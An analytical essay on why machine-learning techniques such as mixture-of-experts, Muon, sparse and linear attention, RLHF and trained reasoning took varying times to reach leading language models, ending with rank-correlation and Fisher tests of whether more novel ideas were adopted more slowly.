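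Balance also matters because the experts sit on different chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.78 trillion weights. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, calculates that storing one copy takes 5.56 terabytes, which would fill about 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the working space needed for training. When a model is split up this way, data that would have moved within one chip has to move between chips. In each expert layer, chips send words to the chips that hold their experts and wait for the results, so one overloaded chip delays all the others.

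Before 2023, developers outside Google had little software for mixture-of-experts models. Lamb's follow-up dates the turning point to December 2023, when the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer. Widely used serving programs gained robust support for such models only in late 2024. Meta built dense models, which use all their weights for every word, until it switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 in April 2025.

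Mixtral came 35 months after the Switch Transformer, and Llama 4 came 51 months after it, which roughly matches Lamb's range of 36 to 48 months. But Mixtral came almost seven years after the 2017 paper and more than 32 years after the 1991 paper. Lamb dates FlashAttention from the first paper on the technique but mixture-of-experts from a later refinement. Starting from 2017 would put mixture-of-experts far outside the category Lamb gives it. The end point is also uncertain, because unconfirmed reports describe GPT-4, released in March 2023, as a mixture-of-experts model.

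Lamb adds another obstacle besides integration cost, which is that nobody would pay for the engineering until dense models became too expensive to enlarge. The gain from mixture-of-experts probably grows with compute, so scale could explain part of the same delay. The case fits Lamb's rule and the scale explanation about equally well.

### Muon

Lamb's three cases shaped the rule, so later techniques make a better test. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in late 2024, is an optimizer, the procedure that decides how to change the weights after each batch of training text. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts every weight separately, based on the recent history of that weight. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once. The proposed change to a matrix, M, usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in many others. Mathematicians can write any matrix as

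M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strength of the push in each. Muon drops Σ and changes the weights in proportion to UVᵀ, so that every direction gets an equal push. A short series of matrix multiplications gives a close approximation to UVᵀ, and GPUs are very good at those.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open Portuguese language models, describes Muon as "a drop-in replacement for Adam". The Tucano developers tried a combination of Muon and AdamW on about 25 billion words and word fragments, found training steadier, and adopted it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), by Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes a difficulty with integrating Muon when training much larger models. Large training runs save memory by giving each chip a slice of every matrix. AdamW can work on a slice because it doesn't need information about neighboring weights, but Muon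 needs the complete matrix.

Khona and colleagues offer several ways around this. Each chip can collect the whole matrix and repeat the calculation, which suits small layers, or the chips can share intermediate results at every step, which suits large ones. They also built an optimizer that assigns whole layers to chips, so the matrices don't need to be reassembled. Both descriptions of Muon are right for their own setting, so how hard it is to integrate, like how efficient it is, can depend on scale.

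In July 2025, seven to nine months after Muon's release, Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Raschka knew of no earlier use on a model with more than 16 billion weights. NVIDIA's paper came a year later. So Moonshot built what it needed before general-purpose software was available.

Standard use has taken longer. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash as other models that use Muon. But *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (May 2026) still calls Adam dominant, and *Monarch-Muon* (October 2026) describes AdamW as the long-time standard. Muon's wait for standard use is best treated as censored at about two years, meaning that it lasted at least that long.

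Some of the remaining reluctance to adopt Muon is unrelated to software. Shen and colleagues found that Muon makes fast progress early in training and then tends to overshoot, though they showed this with a small model and a tiny set of Shakespeare texts. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* examines a mismatch that arises when developers pre-train a model with Adam and then fine-tune it with Muon. A company that already has Adam-trained models therefore has a reason to stay with Adam, even if switching takes no engineering time.

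### Sparse and linear attention

Sparse attention and linear attention both aim to reduce the computation that attention needs in long passages. DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention with V3.2 in September 2025. A small network called the indexer, which needs little computation, scores the earlier words and word fragments. The model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones, typically 2,048, or one in 512 in a passage of about a million. The indexer still has to score everything, so some later models run it in one layer and reuse its choices in the next few.

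Linear attention avoids comparing pairs of words altogether. It keeps a running summary, S, and updates it at each word:

S_new = S_old + φ(k)vᵀ

Here k and v are the word's key and value, and φ is a simple function that stands in for softmax. To produce an output, the layer passes the current word's query through φ and multiplies the result by S. The summary stays the same size however long the passage gets, so doubling the length doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. State-space layers such as Mamba (2023) also keep a running summary, with learned gates that control what stays in it. Neither kind of layer can hold every detail of a long text in a fixed-size summary, so developers build hybrids in which most layers use summaries and the rest use full attention.

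Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* records the designs of open models and a few others with published architectures. A count of its 52 entries from 2026 with at least 100 billion weights shows how common each of the three designs was by late November. A model with both kinds of attention counts in both columns.

| Released in 2026 | Models | Mixture-of-experts | Sparse attention that selects earlier words | Linear-attention or state-space layers |
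|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 11 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| April–June | 13 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| July–September | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| October–November | 13 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

Mixture-of-experts is standard by any definition. The largest dense model in the gallery from 2026 has 33 billion weights. The other columns need more caution because the gallery is a selection, includes some companies several times, and omits the leading closed models.

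DeepSeek Sparse Attention spread quickly. The Chinese company Zhipu used it in GLM-5 in February 2026, less than five months after V3.2, and Tencent, Mistral, Moonshot and Baidu had followed by early November. Five of the 13 latest models contain it, sometimes in modified form. The share of models with selective sparse attention, including similar designs from other companies, passed half in the final quarter, 12 to 14 months after V3.2.

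Whether this refutes Lamb's rule depends on how sparse attention is classified. If it only needs new kernels, it narrowly missed becoming standard within a year, though it still took about half the time the rule allows. But in the notes, Lamb groups large-scale sparse attention with mixture-of-experts, as a change to distributed systems that should take about three years. On that classification, its spread within one retraining cycle is the result Lamb said would prove the rule wrong. The lag is about 20 months, still well short of three years, if counted from a related design that DeepSeek published in February 2025. A defender could instead count from the sparse transformers of 2019, which would make the lag far too long to refute the rule.

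Moonshot's adoption also suggests that a new design need not wait for the next pre-training run. The company released Kimi K3 in July with full attention in 24 of its layers. In November, it converted those layers to sparse attention during post-training for K3.1 Pro.

Linear attention had a much slower start. Raschka traces it to a 2020 paper and says the early versions never caught on because they made models less accurate. MiniMax, a Chinese company, used a linear variant in M1 in June 2025, then returned to full attention for M2 after finding poor accuracy in reasoning and long conversations. In October 2025, Moonshot published Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially the same design scaled up to 2.8 trillion weights. K3 came nine months after Kimi Linear and six years after the 2020 paper.

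Better kernels alone wouldn't have made the 2020 version worth using, because it also needed further ideas, such as more selective rules for updating the summary. Counting those six years as time spent on integration would wrongly attribute a fault in the method to the software.

In December 2025, Lamb called hybrids niche and predicted that pure state-space models would not become the dominant frontier design. "Niche" no longer fits well, since hybrids now include K3 and NVIDIA's 550-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, though they are not standard and their share fell in the last quarter. The prediction about pure models has held so far, since every large model in the table with linear or state-space layers also has attention layers.

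### The hardware lottery

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had the key training method and the basic design for image recognition by the late 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, once people had begun training them on graphics chips designed for video games.

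If Hooker is right, the list of successful techniques is missing some deep ideas because they didn't suit the available hardware and software, and no method of coding novelty can correct that bias. Lamb suggests Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which attracted attention in 2024, as a possible example. They learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, and Lamb estimates that the resulting small, irregular calculations use only about a tenth of a GPU's capacity for multiplying matrices. Nobody has shown whether they would work well in a large language model on better-suited chips, because the experiment is too expensive to run on existing ones.

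The lottery may also get harder to win over time. Chip designers optimize for the methods customers already use, so the alternatives become relatively more expensive with each chip generation. Lamb concludes that the transformer only has to be good enough "and too expensive to escape".

Leading labs arguably no longer take hardware and software as given, and the evidence for this is good in the case of software. Moonshot says in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日* that it wrote its own kernel for K3's linear attention, and that this kernel processes prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as the existing open version on one type of NVIDIA chip. It says it also wrote a library to keep traffic between experts efficient when their loads are uneven. According to Kimi's launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development.

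This should shorten the wait for new kernels, but perhaps by less than it seems. Lamb attributes FlashAttention's delay to testing, standardization and making it work with other people's software. Unlike developers who depend on shared frameworks, a lab that controls its whole system can skip much of that work, which helps explain why Moonshot could move from a small trial to K3 in nine months.

The reply is weaker for chips. NVIDIA announced its first GPU with circuitry designed specifically for transformers in March 2022, nearly five years after the transformer paper, and by then transformers had already succeeded on older chips. A company can build custom chips for a method it is sure about, but they take years to design, and nobody will pay for them until the method has been shown to work. Hooker's lottery therefore still applies to ideas that run very badly on existing GPUs, while ideas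 that run tolerably on them can get tailor-made software within months.

### A coding rule for complementary inputs

Lamb's follow-up includes a scorecard that rates techniques from 0 to 2 on five points: how well the calculation suits GPU kernels, its memory use, how easily it runs in parallel, its effect on serving, and the maturity of the available software. The categories are sensible, but the scores depend on when somebody assigns them, because a technique looks easier to integrate after others have done it. The scorecard puts Mixtral in the kernel category, although Lamb uses mixture-of-experts as the model case for the harder, system-level category. By the time of scoring, other people had already written most of the software.

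The following rule therefore fixes the date first:

1. *Date.* Coders judge each technique against the chips and general-purpose software available on the day of its publication. The inventors' own research code doesn't count.
2. *Scale.* They answer for a model as large as the leading ones of that time, even if the inventors tested something smaller.
3. *Question A.* Does the technique need a new kernel to run at a competitive speed?
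4. *Question B.* Does it need a new way of dividing training among chips?
5. *Question C.* Does it need a new way of dividing a served model among chips?
6. *Question D.* Does it need a feature that no chip on sale has?
7. *Code.* Integration cost is low if all four answers are "no", medium if only A is "yes", and high if B, C or D is "yes".
8. *Other inputs.* Coders separately note any need for more compute than the largest training run so far, for new data, for a capable base model, or for a later technique that fixes a known fault. They also note whether developers can add the technique to a finished model.
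9. *Separation.* The people who code integration cost don't code novelty. They see a description of the method with its claims to originality removed, and no adoption dates.

None of the questions asks how clever or unusual the idea is. An entirely new principle can score low and a routine improvement can score high, as these illustrative codes show:

| Technique | A: kernel | B: training | C: serving | Integration cost |
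|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | no | no | no | low |
| RMSNorm (2019) | no | no | no | low |
| FlashAttention (2022) | yes | no | no | medium |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (2025) | yes | no | no | medium |
| Muon (2024) | no | yes | no | high |
| Mixture-of-experts (2017) | yes | yes | yes | high |

The answer to D is "no" in every row. Lamb would presumably answer "yes" to C for sparse attention, which would raise its rating to high. The transformer and FlashAttention are the most useful pair for separating the two explanations. The transformer rates high for novelty and low for integration effort. FlashAttention is the opposite of what the depth explanation predicts for a slow technique, since it leaves the mathematics of attention unchanged but still needed a new kernel.

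Coders should record when the missing software appeared and who wrote it, but subtracting the wait for it from the lag would be misleading when adoption led to the software being written. PyTorch's developers added FlashAttention because people were already using it, and Moonshot wrote its kernel because it had decided to train K3. In these cases, the date the software appeared can't be treated as an independent cause of the delay.

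## Ideas that waited for capable base models: human feedback and trained reasoning

Even with the right chips and software, a technique may have to wait for a base model good enough to learn from it. This is a common explanation for the slow adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and trained reasoning, the two strongest candidates for insights that developers adopted slowly. RLHF turned programs that predict text into assistants that follow instructions, and trained reasoning taught models to work through a problem before answering. Both changed what a model learns to do, and many later techniques build on them, although measures of training efficiency largely miss their effects.

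The adoption lag of these techniques has two parts. The *demonstration lag* is the time from an idea's first publication to its first convincing demonstration. The *copying lag* is the time from that demonstration until another developer does the same thing.

### How a model learns from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and an algorithm makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. A video game supplies a score to use as the reward, but nothing similar exists for "a good summary". Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two results they preferred and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each result a number, r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is:

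P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then score any number of new results without further human input.

The main model, called the policy, then learns to produce results that score well. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty:

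total reward = r(x, y) − β × log(P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the fraction is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the model that training started from. If an answer has become 100 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into odd text that is unlike the reward model's training data and might be scored too highly. The usual algorithm for the update, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each step can move the policy.

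Christiano and colleagues tested their method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers had already been training systems on human ratings and rankings for several years, and Christiano and colleagues say their basic approach is the same as one from 2012. Their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. A coder using the novelty rule might therefore rate the paper medium instead of high.

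### From video games to ChatGPT

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined human preferences with recordings of people playing, and beat plain imitation in seven of nine games. In September 2019, two groups used human judgments to train programs that summarize text. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* learned a reward from only 2,500 ratings, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those of the best existing systems. At OpenAI, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pre-trained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their summarizers were "smart copiers" that mostly lifted sentences from the original text.

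A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported much better results on summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Longer summaries accounted for some, but not most, of the advantage.

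Stiennon and colleagues used larger models than Ziegler's team, but they also trained their labelers carefully, answered their questions and monitored agreement, which reached 77%. In Ziegler's earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. Because the newer project had both larger models and better labels, the improvement can't be credited to the base model alone.

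Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. They began with GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
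3. The tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, and PPO adjusted it to earn more reward.

The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. People who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The small model was more useful for the requests that OpenAI's customers typically made, but that doesn't mean it knew more or could solve harder problems. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

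OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way on conversations and released it in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the 2017 paper.

### How much of the wait a better base model explains

Several results suggest that RLHF needs a capable base model. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), RLHF lowered small models' scores on a wide range of tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did as well as before or better. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that even simple methods such as careful prompting helped large models more than small ones. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested a related skill, removing offensive words from a text in response to written criticism. GPT-3 succeeded 38.5%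 of the time with 175 billion weights and about 1% of the time with 1.3 billion.

The small InstructGPT model is the main evidence that human feedback did not have to wait for more capable base models. OpenAI's GPT-2 was already similar in size in 2019, with 1.5 billion weights, so size alone would not have ruled out a useful assistant then. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the small InstructGPT was pre-trained on much more text than GPT-2 and learned from a reward model with 6 billion weights.

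A wait for a better base model could account for at most the first three years of the 57 months between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT. The 2017 paper came out in the same month as the transformer paper, a year before the first GPT model and almost three years before GPT-3. InstructGPT used GPT-3, which OpenAI had described 21 months earlier.

Some of the remaining time probably went into finding out what people wanted from such a model. Ouyang and colleagues explain that customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labelers had to write the first ones. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. Such customer prompts are also a complementary input, but developers can get them only by putting an imperfect model into use.

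### Training on answers a program can check

Trained reasoning replaces the reward model with a simple check. A program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs its code on a set of tests. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of reward is one reason the approach became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5.

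DeepSeek gives a full account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning. Every answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, without anyone telling the model how to reason. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question.

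The method had two main forerunners in early 2022. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gives the model examples with the intermediate steps written out. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that this improved results only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) showed that users could leave out the examples and just ask the model to think step by step.

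The other was a way of training on such steps, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published in March:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to right answers. For the other problems, the model sees the right answer and tries to write reasoning that reaches it.
3. The researchers train the original model on everything they kept, then start again with the improved model.

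With this method, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times as large trained to answer directly. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that throwing away wrong answers amounts to giving them a reward of zero, so their loop approximates reinforcement learning. They left a closer study of the connection to future work.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, but gave little detail. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. It had trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake"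 became five to seven times as common. The final R1 model scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1.

### The demonstration lag and the copying lag

| Technique | First publication | Demonstration | Demonstration lag | Copied by | Copying lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, ending at research | June 2017 | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 57 months | Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | 1 month |
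| Human feedback, ending at a product | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 66 months | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023 | 3–4 months |
| Trained reasoning | March 2022 (STaR) | o1, September 2024 | 29 months | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

InstructGPT and o1 were also the first leading models known to use these techniques, so the demonstration lag in those rows is the lag to first use. Almost all of the delay came before there was an impressive result to copy. Other developers then needed only months to follow, although most accounts describe these as deep ideas.

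The copying lags make this look more dramatic than it was, because the copiers had a head start. Anthropic could not have built its assistant in the month after InstructGPT. It was already publishing on the subject in 2021, and two of Christiano's 2017 coauthors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had since moved there.

DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the path from GRPO to R1, notes that the company's earlier work of this kind had relied heavily on worked examples that took a long time to collect. DeepSeek therefore needed to change its approach but did not have to start a new research program. Knowing that o1 worked presumably made that decision easier, even without a published method.

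The split between demonstration lag and copying lag is also somewhat circular, because a demonstration tends to look convincing in hindsight if others copied it soon afterward. If the 2020 summarization study counts as the demonstration of RLHF, the demonstration lag falls from 57 months to 39, and the copying lag rises from one month to 19. A fair study would define a convincing demonstration before looking at who copied it. One possible definition is the first result in which the technique beats the best existing model on a broad set of tasks.

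### What small models show about reasoning

If trained reasoning had to wait for better base models, the same training should fail on weak ones. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and that the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The training worked once the company moved to models with 32 billion weights or more.

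The way GRPO learns could explain this. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 81% of the time. At a 1% chance, that falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. A weak model facing hard problems therefore spends most of its training on questions where every attempt fails and it learns nothing. STaR had a similar limit, since GPT-2 was too weak to start the process even on arithmetic.

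But DeepSeek's later experiments make size look less important. Several used Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Starting model | Weights | Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math | 7 billion | Alibaba's ordinary post-training | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-Math | 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
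| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | imitating R1's answers | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | imitating R1's answers | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 77.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the score of a model with 7 billion weights, the same size as one that had failed earlier. The successful model had been pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics, which suggests that what matters is how often a base model can already solve the problems, and that training data, not only size, can improve this. The models trained to imitate R1 also support this. They could carry out long reasoning after training on enough examples of it, so their size had mainly limited their ability to learn it without examples.

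Differences in training data also complicate the comparison with earlier years. DeepSeek says its base model's training text included a large amount of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The training text of a base model from early 2022 would have included hardly any such answers. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math a month before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's answers, though it could have included answers from earlier chatbots.

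### Whether the training adds abilities or draws them out

The base-model explanation fits best if training only draws out what a model can already do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence for this view. Studies from 2025 found that base models already go back over failed steps and check their own work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In a 2026 study, beginning the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the benefit of training without any training.

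*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training also creates new abilities. The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up given enough attempts, but it doesn't on some controlled tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target. To explain this, the paper proposes that training improves simple skills, which the model can then join into chains of reasoning that it could not complete before.

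A calculation shows why the two sides are hard to separate. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve it 60% of the time. This looks like a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

Whether training draws out existing abilities or builds new abilities from simpler ones, the base model must already have the abilities that training starts from. The disagreement therefore matters less than it seems to for the question of delay, but neither account establishes when base models first became good enough.

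### The case that the ideas were neglected

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, thinks much of this could have happened sooner. He led the team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. In an interview quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he said that "with full hindsight" a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. In TeamDay's summary, the delay came from a lack of insight rather than resources.

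"Full hindsight" includes years of lessons about data, scaling and training settings. Schulman's example was nanoGPT, a small program written by one person, but it reproduces a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than GPT-3.5. His remark is a well-informed guess about a whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

The evidence of neglect is better for reasoning. STaR's loop was public in March 2022 and worked on a model that anyone could download. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model. Many companies could have afforded that amount in 2023. Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek also tried scoring every step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers, as game-playing programs do. Neither of these more elaborate methods worked well enough at scale, so at least part of the difficulty was knowing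 which of several plausible ideas to pursue.

Long reasoning also required models that could handle long texts. R1-Zero's answers could run to 32,768 words and word fragments, and its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit late in training. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048, including the question. A lab that tried the recipe in 2022 would have had to stop the model long before it reached the lengths at which R1-Zero did best. By 2023, leading models could handle much longer texts, so neglect is a more plausible explanation for the delay in the last year and a half before o1 than for the delay before that.

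If the ideas had to wait for capable base models, their depth did little to delay them, which weakens the claim that depth causes delay. If they would have worked earlier, they were delayed because people failed to see the value of something already in print, and that is more likely to happen again with another unfamiliar idea.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could take an open base model from 2022, such as Meta's OPT with 175 billion weights, extend the length of text it can handle, and train it with R1-Zero's method on problems of suitable difficulty. A large improvement would mean that a capable enough base model was available more than two years before o1. A failure would favor the base-model explanation if the same setup worked on a recent model.

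## Testing whether deeper ideas were adopted more slowly

Twelve techniques have both a dated adoption lag and enough evidence to code. They were hand-picked and are famous, with well-documented histories, so the calculations below illustrate how the test works but can't settle whether deeper ideas were adopted more slowly.

### The twelve techniques together

The lags below run to first use.

| Technique | Published | First leading model | Lag in months | Novelty | Gain | Missing inputs |
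|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla scaling | March 2022 | Chinchilla | 0 | low | large | low |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2 | 2 | low | small | low |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | medium | – | low |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | LLaMA | 9 | low | small | medium |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2 | 9 | medium | – | high |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT | 12 | high | large | low |
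| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | PaLM | 14 | medium | small | low |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher | 26 | low | small | low |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM | 26 | medium | small | low |
| Trained reasoning | March 2022 | o1 | 29 | high | new ability | high |
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | Switch Transformer | 48 | high | large | high |
| Human feedback | June 2017 | InstructGPT | 57 | high | new ability | high |

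Gains of 2× or more count as large, and "new ability" ranks above large gains. Multi-token prediction and Muon have no entry because it isn't settled whether their gains reach 2×.

The table omits generality in the narrow sense, meaning whether people other than the inventors saw a benefit, because the answer is yes in every row. Developers don't keep techniques that work only for their inventors, so a sample of adopted techniques can't show whether generality affects adoption speed.

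Techniques are rated for missing inputs the same way as for integration cost, except that a technique also rates high if it needed a capable base model that did not yet exist.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures whether two things tend to rise together. It uses only the rank of each value, so one very long lag can't dominate the result. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Tied techniques each get the average of the positions they occupy, so the four low-novelty techniques, which occupy positions 1 to 4, each get 2.5.

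| Novelty | Novelty rank | Lag ranks | Sum of lag ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 | Chinchilla 1, grouped-query 2, FlashAttention 4.5, RMSNorm 8.5 | 16 |
| Medium | 6.5 | multi-token 3, Muon 4.5, rotary 7, SwiGLU 8.5 | 23 |
| High | 10.5 | transformer 6, reasoning 10, mixture-of-experts 11, human feedback 12 | 39 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each technique's two ranks and add the products: 2.5 × 16 + 6.5 × 23 + 10.5 × 39 = 599.
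2. Subtract the total expected if novelty and lag were unrelated, which is 12 × 6.5² = 507. This leaves 92, the shared variation.
3. Find the spread of each set of ranks by adding their squares and subtracting 507. The spread is 635 − 507 = 128 for novelty and 649 − 507 = 142 for lag.
4. Divide the shared variation by the square root of the product of the spreads: ρ = 92 / √(128 × 142) = 0.68.

The other correlations are calculated the same way. The p-value is the approximate chance of a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, if the criterion were unrelated to lag.

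| Criterion | Techniques | Shared variation | Spread of criterion | Spread of lag | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 12 | 92 | 128 | 142 | 0.68 | 0.015 |
| Gain | 10 | 35.5 | 70 | 82 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Missing inputs | 12 | 66.75 | 110 | 142 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Missing inputs, ignoring base models | 12 | 6.25 | 82.5 | 142 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

Novelty has the strongest correlation with adoption lag, while the need for new kernels and distributed software has almost no correlation with it. This appears to support the claim that deeper ideas are adopted more slowly, but the estimate is imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the novelty correlation runs from 0.18 to 0.90, so the correlation could be weak or very strong.

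State-space layers could be a thirteenth case, but their lag depends on which models count as leading. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) lists Jamba among the hybrid models in production. Jamba came out in March 2024, four months after the Mamba paper. If it counts as a leading model and state-space layers count as highly novel, adding them lowers the novelty correlation to 0.52. If only the largest models count, the lag was over two years and the correlation stays at about 0.7. State-space layers have still not become standard three years after Mamba, so their lag to standard use is censored.

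### Fisher's exact test

A simpler test sorts the techniques into four cells. Half the techniques count as fast and half as slow, split at the median lag of 13 months.

| | Fast (12 months or less) | Slow (14 months or more) |
|---|---|---|
| High novelty | 1 | 3 |
| Low or medium novelty | 5 | 3 |

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least this lopsided. There are 495 ways to choose which four of the twelve techniques are highly novel. In 120 of them, exactly three of the four are slow (20 ways to choose three of the six slow techniques, times 6 ways to choose one fast one). In another 15, all four are slow. Counting the equally lopsided tables in the other direction doubles the total to 270, so p = 270/495 = 0.55.

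Fisher's test can give a different result from the rank correlation because it uses less information. It treats rotary embedding, at 14 months, and human feedback, at 57, as equally slow. There were also too few cases for the test to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even if all four highly novel techniques had been slow, p would have been 30/495, or 0.06.

The choice of cutoff matters even more. If "slow" means more than 27 months, the slow techniques are trained reasoning, mixture-of-experts and human feedback, all highly novel. Only 9 of the 495 ways to label four of the twelve techniques highly novel would include all three, so p falls to 0.02. Anyone who picks the cutoff after seeing the lags can report either no evidence or strong evidence from the same twelve techniques.

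### The exceptions

The most informative techniques are those that don't fit the explanation that deeper ideas take longer to adopt. The transformer was adopted quickly despite its novelty, while RMSNorm, a minor change, was adopted slowly. SwiGLU and rotary embedding were also adopted slowly, so they are exceptions too if medium novelty counts as minor.

RMSNorm is the clearest of these cases because it rates low on both novelty and missing inputs. It also improved efficiency only slightly, so developers had little reason to adopt it quickly. A long lag can simply mean that a technique wasn't worth much effort to adopt.

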